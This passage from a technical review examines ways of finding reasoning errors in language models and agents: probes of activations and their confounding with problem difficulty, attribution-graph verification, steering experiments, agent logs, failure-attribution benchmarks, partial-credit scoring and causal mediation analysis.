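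Freja and colleagues conclude that medical reasoning relies on mechanisms that token probabilities reflect less well, but simpler explanations are possible. MedQA is multiple-choice, so some correct answers are guesses, which blurs the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. Solution length also relates differently to accuracy on the two datasets. Qwen2.5-7B solved 60% of the MATH problems on which it wrote few steps and 31% of those on which it wrote many, while its accuracy on MedQA was 51% for short solutions and 58% for long ones. In mathematics, a predictor can therefore benefit from any feature that varies with length.

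### What a probe reads

At each layer, a Transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from such a list. Most probes of reasoning errors are linear:

probability of error = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here the h's are the activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space along which the predicted probability of error rises.

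A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it, as Ye and colleagues also point out. The probe may also rely on something else that varies with the property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the entire result.

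### The hidden-error study

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that models detect errors internally without revealing them in their text. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of 100 MATH solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 other solutions, the probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence reached only 0.67, because it was nearly as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as for correct ones (4.87).

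For the first step alone, a probe on the activations reached 0.79, and a classifier that counted the words in the text reached 0.59. The researchers interpret the gap of 0.20 as information that the model encodes but does not express in its text. However, the activations also reflect the preceding question, which was not part of the text classifier's input, and word counts capture mathematics poorly. The gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question rather than information about a particular error.

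The paper also states that the first step gives 98% of the performance of the whole trace. The 98% comes from comparing the first step's 0.79 with 0.80, the whole-trace result on a set of only 89 solutions, not with the headline figure of 0.95.

To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. They measured the separation by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The table's last column converts d into an approximate AUROC, assuming that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

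| Model | AUROC across problems | Problems with both outcomes | Cohen's d within problems | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.96 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 (cross-validated) | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.85 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The separation is much weaker within problems for most models, including the one that produced the main result. The drop is small for Qwen2.5-7B, so problem difficulty may not explain all of the separation, but 13 problems are too few to be sure. The paper's text gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.83 for this comparison, but its table gives values of 0.13 to 0.69 for the first four models.

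Best-of-N selection provides another test. All the candidates answer the same question, so a probe that only detects hard questions is no help in choosing among them. With 12 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's choice was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for majority voting. At least one of the 12 was correct on 88% of the problems. With solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's choice was correct 70% of the time and a random choice 72%. Despite its score of 0.95 across problems, the probe was therefore of little use for telling good solutions from bad ones on the same problem.

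### How much the problem gives away

A model's activations contain some information about whether it will succeed before it writes anything. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt. On datasets with equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes predicted the outcome with 60–76% accuracy. BERT, a small language model given only the text, was less accurate on all six datasets. The model has not yet written any steps at that point, so the probes can only be using its representation of the problem. In two of the six datasets, later activations did not significantly improve the prediction.

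David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed Qwen3-8B after only four tokens of reasoning to predict whether it would solve a problem, and reached an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that used entropy and length got at most 0.59. David interprets the result as an early self-assessment by the model. The dataset contained 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems, but this balance does not remove the effect of difficulty, because Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A predictor using only the difficulty group would therefore have an AUROC of 0.77.

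David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it captured more than the easy and hard labels. But problems within each group still differ in difficulty, and the study had only one solution per problem, so it could not compare attempts at the same problem. Generation stopped at 512 tokens, a limit that 566 of the 1,500 traces reached. If the model had not yet answered in those traces, the probe may partly have been predicting which problems need long solutions.

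Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how comparisons across problems and within problems combine:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. Suppose an easy problem has 9 correct solutions out of 10 and a hard one has 1 out of 10, and a predictor gives every solution to the easy problem the same high score and every solution to the hard one the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs, 81 are in the right order, 1 is in the wrong order and 18 are ties, which count half. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the predictor is no better than chance within each problem. When a study has only one solution per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC is no evidence that the predictor can distinguish correct from incorrect solutions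 to the same problem.

Bulut also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. Across 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of other attempts at the same problem predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the text of the question or the solution.

Bulut then reconstructed David's experiment using a dataset of 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across problems, close to David's 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, it scored 0.496, and it stayed at chance throughout the first 512 tokens. Its score across problems fell to about 0.55 after 32 tokens, perhaps because the activations at first reflected the prompt and then lost that information. David's probe stayed near 0.8 for about 100 tokens, so the reconstruction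 matches the early result better than the later ones.

These early activations did contain some information about individual attempts. When Bulut trained a probe on differences within problems, it reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, likewise found that early activations added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but still separated two answers to the same question.

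Probes can also detect how difficult a problem is. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), linear probes explained up to 22–37% of the variation in the difficulty of programming problems, depending on the reasoning model, after the researchers removed the effect of trace length.

The same doubt applies to the token measures of Thoria and colleagues, who also used one trace per question. Bulut tested whether 15 measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy, improved a prediction based on the question alone. On held-out problems, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, and the confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The test covered only 17 problems and two small models, so it remains unclear whether such measures help. Developers who want to use a probe or a token measure to find faulty solutions should therefore compare it with a predictor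 that uses only the question, and test it on several attempts at each problem.

### Circuit-based verification

A linear probe gives a score for error but does not show which computation went wrong. At Meta, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to find this out by examining how information flowed through Llama-3.1-8B during each step. Their method has four stages:

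1. **Transcoders.** Each layer contains a block that processes every token separately, and its internal values are hard to interpret. The researchers replace it with a transcoder, a network trained to produce nearly the same output from a large set of features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, but only 128 can be active at once, which makes it easier to find out what each one responds to. One feature, for example, is strongly associated with multiplication.
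2. **Attribution graph.** A program works backwards from the model's scores for the next token at the end of a step. It records which features and input tokens influenced those scores, and how strongly they influenced one another.
3. **Graph features.** The program keeps the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence and summarizes them in numbers. These include how many transcoder features are active, how strongly, how densely the graph is connected, and how short the path is from the question to the output.
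4. **Classifier.** A set of small decision trees learns from labelled steps to predict whether a step is wrong.

The researchers tested the method on arithmetic expressions, on logical expressions made of "true" and "false", and on GSM8K. As in PRM800K, their labels stop at the first wrong step. The method reached an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic, 0.76 on logic and 0.70 on GSM8K, compared with 0.76, 0.59 and 0.63 for the best competing methods.

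Even with a score of 0.92, the classifier is not a practical error detector when errors are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of the errors, the classifier also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. Among 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument, since building a graph for every step takes far more computation than running a probe.

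The study's comparison does not show that graphs are better than good probes. Its linear probe scored only 0.53 to 0.56. On two of the three datasets, the researchers selected the first layer for the probe, where the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. The shape of the graph also contributed little. On arithmetic, AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.91 without the features that describe connections and paths, and to 0.88 without those that describe how active and influential the nodes were.

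On GSM8K, a graph computed just before a step began predicted errors as well as one computed at the step's end. The classifier may therefore have recognized situations in which the model was likely to fail, rather than errors that had already happened. On arithmetic, the end-of-step graph was clearly better (0.92 against 0.86), and the method kept its lead among expressions of equal length, so in that setting it probably detects something about the faulty computation itself.

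The signs of error depended on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best method that needed no training. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on logic problems, slightly worse than chance. Anyone using this approach on a new kind of problem would need labelled steps from that kind of problem.

### Two repaired calculations

Because the graph consists of identifiable features, Zhao and colleagues could try to correct an error by changing one of them. In the first case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, and ended with 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph contained a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. The researchers reran the solution up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and reached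 147.

In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9). It correctly found 41 inside the parentheses but then subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These edits show that the features influenced what the model did next. Two examples cannot show how often such edits would fix an error or spoil a correct step. Zhao and colleagues also do not report whether changing an unrelated feature in the same place would have altered the answer.

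### Attempts to repair reasoning with error signals

Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that an error signal is diagnostic but not causal, after trying four interventions:

- *Steering.* They reduced the part of the activations that lies along the probe's error direction. Accuracy rose by at most 3 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 7-billion one. The strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.
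- *Selection.* They used the probe to choose among several solutions, with the poor results described above.
- *Self-correction.* They asked the model to revise solutions. Always retrying lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only solutions known to be wrong raised it by 1.
- *Patching.* They inserted activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend of the two lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

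Only steering and patching change the activations, so the other two test whether the signal is useful, not whether it helps cause the error. Patching is also a crude test, because activations from one solution carry information about that solution's words and intermediate results and may not fit another solution. The collapse to zero shows that the blend disrupted the model, but that would happen whether or not the activations contained a cause of the error.

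In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which goes against the paper's conclusion that all four methods failed. Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems. If so, the model solved only two more problems, which is too small a gain to show that the repair works.

A more systematic test comes from Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Unlike an ordinary word problem, the game allows a program to determine after every move whether the target is still within reach. With 2, 3 and 10 and a target of 16, for example, multiplying 2 by 3 leaves a solution, while adding them leaves none unless the player goes back. (An example of a dead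 end in the paper is mistaken: after 6 × 75 = 450, the player can still reach 425 as 450 − (3 × (50 ÷ 10) + 10).)

By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then steered the model along three kinds of direction: those taken from the probes, the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect cases, and a vector optimized directly to make correct answers more likely.

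None of the interventions brought a consistent benefit. On 256 test problems, the best settings shown for steering attention heads corrected five wrong answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. Steering with the probe direction in all 22 attention heads corrected three answers and spoiled seven. Intervening more often mainly increased the number of spoiled answers. Steering changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, but it did not make the model more accurate.

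### What could reconcile the results

The repairs that worked made a more specific change than those that failed. Zhao and colleagues altered a feature tied to a particular operation, at the point where the model chose the wrong operation. The failed repairs reduced a general error direction, which combines many kinds of mistake. Reducing it does not determine which correction the model makes, such as adding before multiplying, using another theorem or rereading the question.

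If a probe mostly detects difficulty, there is even less reason to expect steering against it to work. A model may represent a problem as hard because it lacks a method for solving it, and changing that representation does not supply the method. This could explain much of the result with MATH problems, but it is less convincing for the number game, where the labels also tracked whether a solution was still possible after each move.

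The timing of steering may also matter. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) points out that a solution can be correct for many steps before a single error, so constant steering may disturb the correct steps. Its method monitors the outputs of attention heads and steers them only when they drift towards a region associated with errors. It outperformed constant steering on reasoning benchmarks with Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS models. This is evidence that activations can help repair reasoning, although it does not show that the drift causes the errors. Timing alone is unlikely to be enough, since Nwadike and colleagues also tried steering at single points and found no consistent gain.

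The evidence also differs in type, since the two successful edits are selected cases and the failed interventions are results averaged over many problems. A method that repairs some errors and causes as many others could produce both results. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) treats probe findings as suggestive unless a successful intervention accompanies them. By that standard, Zhao and colleagues have evidence of a cause in two calculations, and the general error directions found so far are better suited to choosing which solutions to check than to correcting them.

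## Records of tool calls, intermediate results and program states

An agent that edits files or calls tools leaves evidence outside its reasoning text. A program can record each tool call, its arguments and its result, any changes to files or database entries, and which tests passed after each edit. These process variables describe the state of the problem, while a reasoning trace is the model's account of it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* and note that a trace may not reflect that state faithfully.

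### What a log shows and what it misses

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) logged 220 failed runs by three agent systems. For each step they recorded which component acted, everything it received, what it produced, and the name, arguments, output and status of any tool call.

Tool calls, intermediate results and program states are often easier to check than prose because a program can compare them with known values. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office of an online shop. Its checker needs no language model to compare the final records with the expected ones, including refunds to the cent, cancelled orders, stock levels and required emails.

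An agent can also record intermediate results in fixed fields, but an error may not be visible from the values alone. In the manatee problem, the valid trace and the wrong-input trace would both have 16 for the organs per manatee and 14 for the final answer. They differ only in which quantities were used to calculate the 16. The log should therefore record the source of every input along with the result.

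Even a complete log may not show that an agent took a good action for a bad reason. For example, an agent might rely on an outdated refund policy that happens to give the same amount as the current one. The refund would be correct, but the agent might get the next one wrong. The log would hint at this problem only if it also showed which policy the agent opened.

Omissions are also hard to see, because an action that never happened has no entry in the record. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer-service runs. An action made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them (11.1%). In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded, often with a polite message handing the customer to a human. Finding such a failure requires a list of what should have happened.

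### Comparing a run with a list

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. List the states that every correct solution must pass through.
2. Log the corresponding values while the agent works.
3. Compare the log with the list after each action.
4. Mark the first departure, meaning a wrong value or a required state that is still missing when a later action depends on it.

It also helps to record the kind of error. *ARCHER* (2026) sorts first errors by whether they occur in planning, calling a tool, reading its result, verifying or answering.

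The comparison is simplest when only one sequence is correct. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computes MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through a long chain of tool calls that each depend on earlier results. The correct value at every step is known, so every failure can be traced to an exact step. In most failed runs, the model lost track of the calculation, for example by skipping or repeating a step, and arithmetic errors were rare. One skip, from step 40 to step 48, recurred only in failing runs, a pattern that scoring the final fingerprint alone could not have revealed.

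Most tasks allow several routes, so the list should contain conditions instead of a fixed sequence. The checker in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) replays a model's search for a plan, accepts any order of steps that the rules allow, and records the first detectable error. It checks the final plan separately. In 213 of the 218 first errors in final plans, the plan applied a rule when the inventory lacked the necessary inputs. The condition that the inputs are in stock applies to every route.

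Before using such a list of conditions, a developer can check it against successful solutions that took different routes. If a successful solution violates a condition, that condition is not necessary for success.

### A failed repair

Suppose an online shop stores prices as text, such as "1,250". The function parse_price converts the text to a number, and the function total applies a 10% discount. A customer reports that an item priced at 1,250 costs 0.90 instead of 1,125. This happens because parse_price stops reading at the comma and returns 1.

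Two agents try to fix the bug. Before editing, each must name the suspected faulty function, and a program then calls that function in isolation with a suitable input.

| Logged item | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reproduced | Yes, 0.90 | Yes, 0.90 |
| Suspected function | total | parse_price |
| Function called on its own | total(1250) = 1,125, correct | parse_price("1,250") = 1, **wrong** |
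| Edit | Applies the discount to the whole order instead of each item | Replaces the comma with a decimal point |
| Price after the edit | 1 | 1.25 |
| Final test | Fails | Fails |
| First departure | Diagnosis | Edit |

Both runs fail the final test. The log shows that agent A attributed the failure to a function that works, so its edit could not have helped. Agent B found the fault but repaired it incorrectly, so it needs only a better edit.

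A third agent might remove the commas when the shop imports its prices, without changing parse_price. A list that required an edit to parse_price would mark this working repair as wrong, while the condition "the price that reaches total is 1,250" accepts both repairs. For the same reason, the diagnosis check should accept the import step as a possible location of the fault.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests. They replayed each run's commands, checked that the same files changed and the same outputs appeared, and then had the agent continue from many intermediate points. This gave them step values for program states and took an average of 331 continuations per run.

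They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 162 labels fell where the chance of success dropped most, and 43 came after the agent had almost no chance left. The researchers directly measured the change in that chance at 95 labelled steps and found no drop at 64 of them.

Those 64 labels could still be correct. If the agent would adopt the same wrong diagnosis in nearly every continuation, writing it down hardly changes the chance of success. Two thirds of the labels also came from runs in which the chance of success fell over several steps, so often no single step was decisive. Even so, restarting at a model's label did not raise expected success, while restarting at the point chosen from the measured values raised it from 0.44 to 0.57.

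### Benchmarks for failure attribution

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step, and often the agent, that caused a run to fail. The most widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people marked the decisive step in each. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed the teams in the other 58, which are much longer.

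*Who&When Pro* creates failures by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserting an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, it keeps the run only if the error makes it fail, so the location of a cause is known without human judgement.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores among the recent results on both benchmarks. In this method, a language model builds a graph showing which earlier steps each step takes information from. The method then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another agent misreads it at step 16, and the count of shared films at step 19 is five instead of six. The graph links the three steps, and comparing the ranking with how it was used shows that the error entered at step 16.

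| Benchmark | Failed runs | Source of the label | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Human judgement | 52.7% (*DeFA*) |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 220 | Expert judgement with full inputs | 33.3% (agent that can rerun steps) |
| *Who&When Pro* | 12,326 | Inserted error | 80.3% on 300 text runs (*DeFA*) |

Step accuracy counts only exact matches, so it understates how often simple methods come close to an error. When GLM-5.2 read a whole Who&When run at once, it identified the labelled step 17.9% of the time, but came within one step 46.7% of the time and within three steps 68.5%. Deng and colleagues' method, using the same model, scored 52.7%, 57.1% and 71.7% on the same measures. Its main advantage is therefore in picking the exact step from among its neighbours.

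Stronger models also do fairly well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several directly. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the shorter runs (52.4%), and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the longer ones (39.3%). These percentages are rough, because they imply that the test used only 63 short and 28 long runs. GPT-5.6 Terra's overall step accuracy would be about 47% if its results were weighted by the sizes of the two groups in the full benchmark.

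Inserted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. When reading the whole run, GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on *Who&When Pro*, almost four times its score on *Who&When*. An error added to a run that was going well may stand out from the steps around it, whereas a natural failure often results from several mistakes. Disputed labels in *Who&When* may also explain some of the difference.

Logs can also lack the information needed to locate an error. Who&When records agents' outputs but not their inputs, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* finds that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. In the study's own benchmark, an agent that investigated the log found the right step 17% of the time without inputs and system descriptions, and 30% with them. Letting it also rerun parts of the system raised this only to 33%.

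The benchmarks do not all define the failure step in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin, where the state first deviated in a way that led to failure, from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns the failure to the last missed chance of recovery. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent responsible for checking facts lets it through, it labels the second agent's step. Because these definitions differ, two methods can choose different steps in such a run without either being wrong about what happened.

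Guessing can also score well if the labels tend to fall in the same position. When an agent gave up, Naagarajan and Streif followed the convention of labelling the point where it stopped. As a result, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their test sets. On Who&When, the best fixed position matched only 12% to 16% of the labels, so the current scores there depend on reading the runs.

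### Scoring a diagnosis by the repair

Canale and Soulis use no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. A program restores the records to their state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action, since some continuations succeed without the replacement. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

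In one run of 44 steps, the agent issued the refunds correctly but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine of the 13 models tested rewrote the email, and four or five of the five continuations from each rewrite succeeded, compared with one of five from the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none from the original step. If step 43 were the labelled error, their answer would be scored as wrong. Another model changed a refund at step 42, one step before the email, and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund. A diagnosis close to the labelled step is therefore not necessarily useful.

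Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This score measures whether a model can find an effective repair, which may come well after the original mistake, so it is more useful for rescuing a run than for learning why it went wrong.

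### Steps that a program can run

A written explanation can also be executed. In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a model writes its solution as a list of operations on named variables, without intermediate values or the final answer. A second model interprets the list without seeing the problem, and ordinary software does the calculations. If the result matches the correct answer, the list contained a complete method for reaching it.

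Yang tested this with GPT-4o-mini, using four prompting methods and 200 problems from each dataset. On average, running the steps reproduced 98.1% of the model's correct answers on GSM8K and 95.4% on MATH, but only 38.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Runs on HotpotQA often fail because the steps lack a fact, not because the reasoning is invalid.

The way a model writes its steps also affects whether running them reproduces its answer. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a prompt that asked for a plan first had similar accuracy (71.5% and 70.0%). Running the steps reproduced 95.8% of the correct answers from chain-of-thought prompting but only 45.7% of those from the planning prompt, evidently because many of the plans were too incomplete to follow.

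A successful run shows that the steps are sufficient to produce the answer, but not that the model used them to find it or that each step is right. The faulty addition in the wrong-input manatee trace, for instance, would still run and lead to 14. Running the same instructions on the variant with one more salivary gland per manatee would expose the error. Yang also tests steps on variants of a problem.

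Running a model's steps in software can separate a bad plan from a bad calculation. If the slip trace were a list of operations, the software would get 14 where the model had written 15, showing that only the arithmetic was wrong. This inference depends on the model that interprets the steps, which might fill a gap in the instructions without recording it.

### Partial credit and valid surprises

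A test of only the final result gives the same score to an agent that left one required line out of an email and an agent that did nothing. Partial credit distinguishes them by awarding points for checkpoints, such as finding the current policy, issuing each refund and informing the customer.

The points need a baseline. Suppose the shop in the repair example has 20 tests, and 19 of them pass before anyone touches the code. Agent A's useless edit leaves 19 passing, so it would score 95%, exactly what it would have scored by doing nothing. A fairer measure is

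credit = (run's score − score for doing nothing) ÷ (full score − score for doing nothing)

Agent A then gets zero, and an agent that breaks working tests gets a negative score. Canale and Soulis ran a related check on 720 generated tasks and confirmed that doing nothing always failed and a correct solution always passed.

A checklist can still penalize a solution that its writer did not expect. If it awards points for opening a certain file, an agent that finds the same information with a search doesn't get them. The step reward that Palandye and colleagues used had the same flaw. Language-model judges can make similar mistakes without a checklist. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while two annotators who did not know the outcomes, one human and one model, marked mistakes in at most one run. Some of the runs may have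 contained real mistakes that the agent later repaired, but a scorer that deducted points for each mistake would give many working solutions less than full marks.

The safest approach is to give full credit to any run that reaches the required final state without a forbidden action, such as deleting a test, and to use checkpoints only to describe the runs that fail. For failed runs, knowing which checkpoints were passed is more informative than the total score, because two agents with the same score could need different fixes.

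The final test can be faulty too. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that determines whether an agent failed a software task because of its own error or a defect in the task. It can run code and tests and read error logs. Its best version agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.833 against 0.929). Weaker models too often misclassified the agent's errors as task defects, so a developer who uses one to clean up a benchmark could discard sound problems that the agent could not solve.

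## Testing whether a process variable is a cause

Suppose that in the logs, runs with a wrong plan fail far more often than runs with a correct one. A wrong plan then predicts failure but may not cause it, because a difficult task can lead to both. To test whether the plan is a cause, a developer has to find out what would have happened with a different plan. Mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods, turns this question into quantities that an experiment can measure.

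### Treatment, mediator and outcome

The treatment is what the developer changes, such as the instruction in the prompt. The outcome is the result of interest, such as whether the answer is right. A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome, such as whether the model's plan is correct. If a new instruction doesn't change the plans, they cannot explain a change in accuracy, even if the answers depend heavily on them.

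Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, define the effects by comparing average outcomes under different combinations of treatment and mediator. Let Y(a, b) be the accuracy when the model works under instruction a but follows a plan that it would have written under instruction b, where 0 is the old instruction and 1 the new one. Then:

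total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

indirect effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

The direct effect is the effect the instruction has without changing the plan. The indirect effect is the effect of changing only the plan, and the two add up to the total effect.

The combination Y(1, 0) never occurs in ordinary use, because a model normally follows a plan written under the same instruction. Experiments on people cannot create it, since nobody knows what value of the mediator a treated person would have had without the treatment. A developer can come much closer with a language model by copying a plan from a run under one instruction into a run under the other.

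### Two effects that cancel

In an invented example, a new instruction raises the share of correct plans from 60% to 80%. It also makes the model worse at carrying out a correct plan, so success after one falls from 90% to 70%. Success after a wrong plan stays at 10%. Accuracy under the old instruction is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58%, and under the new one it is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58%. Crossing the plans with the instructions gives four results:

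| Instruction during execution | Plans from the old instruction | Plans from the new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 58% | 74% |
| New | 46% | 58% |

Both routes from the top left cell to the bottom right one add up to zero. Changing the execution first takes away 12 points, and the better plans then add 12. Changing the plans first adds 16 points, and the worse execution then takes away 16.

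The two decompositions differ because how much a correct plan helps depends on how well the model carries it out. Under the old instruction, a correct plan raises the chance of success by 80 points (from 10% to 90%), so increasing the share of correct plans by 20 points adds 16 points to the success rate. Under the new instruction, a correct plan raises the chance by only 60 points, so the same increase adds 12. Similarly, the worse execution lowers the chance of success by 20 points when the plan is correct, which happens in 60% of runs with the old plans and 80% with the new ones.

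Nguyen and colleagues do not regard this difference as a defect. The share of the effect that goes through the plan has a single value only if plan and execution do not interact, and there is no reason to assume that. They suggest using the first route to test whether a mediator plays any part, using the second to test whether the treatment also works in other ways, and reporting both when the aim is to describe the effect. The older method of multiplying two regression coefficients usually leaves out the interaction, so it would give one figure here and hide the difference.

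A developer who measured only outcomes would have concluded that the new instruction has no effect and would probably have discarded it. Measuring only the plans would have shown a clear improvement. Judging by the four cells, a better option is to use the new instruction for planning and the old one for execution, which should give 74%. With 1,000 independent runs per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 2 points, so effects of 12 and 16 points would be easy to detect.

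### Difficult problems

Without such an experiment, the developer has only ordinary runs, where difficulty can make an irrelevant plan look important, just as it made some probes look better than they were. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 90% of the plans are correct, and 90% of the answers are right whether the plan is correct or not. On hard problems, both figures are 30%, and the plan again makes no difference. Across all runs, 75% of those with a correct plan succeed, compared with 37.5% of those with a wrong one, even though the plan has no effect on the answer.

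Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for differences between problems. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. A language model converted each trace into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The researchers then subtracted each question's average from the results to isolate differences between attempts at the same question. A larger share of abandoned steps was associated with lower accuracy in all ten models and on both datasets, more consistently than trace length or the amount of checking was.

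This comparison controls for the question but not for what happens during an attempt. An early misreading, for example, could lead to both abandoned steps and a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. In the first, they sampled 64 solutions per problem and chose the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. They call this causal evidence, but any good predictor of correctness would improve the choice, even one with no influence on the answer.

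In the second intervention, the researchers changed the traces. They took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers and had the model continue from just after an abandoned attempt, from just before it, or from a version that replaced the attempt with a short summary. Each figure in the table is the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and abandoned attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt summarized | Attempt removed |
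|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, which Feng and colleagues attribute to failed attempts biasing the reasoning that follows. But some gain was to be expected, because every trace had ended in a wrong answer. The step value of a failing trace has to fall somewhere, so going back to an earlier point tends to help regardless of what text is removed. Cutting equally long passages that were not abandoned attempts, and repeating the test on traces with right answers, would show how much of the gain comes from the failed attempts.

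### Assigning the plan at random

Random assignment deals with difficulty and with accidents during a run at the same time. For the plan example, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Have the model write several plans for each problem under each instruction.
2. Start a new run on the same problem under a randomly chosen instruction, and insert a randomly chosen plan.
3. Let the model finish, and check the answer.
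4. Average the answers in each of the four cells.

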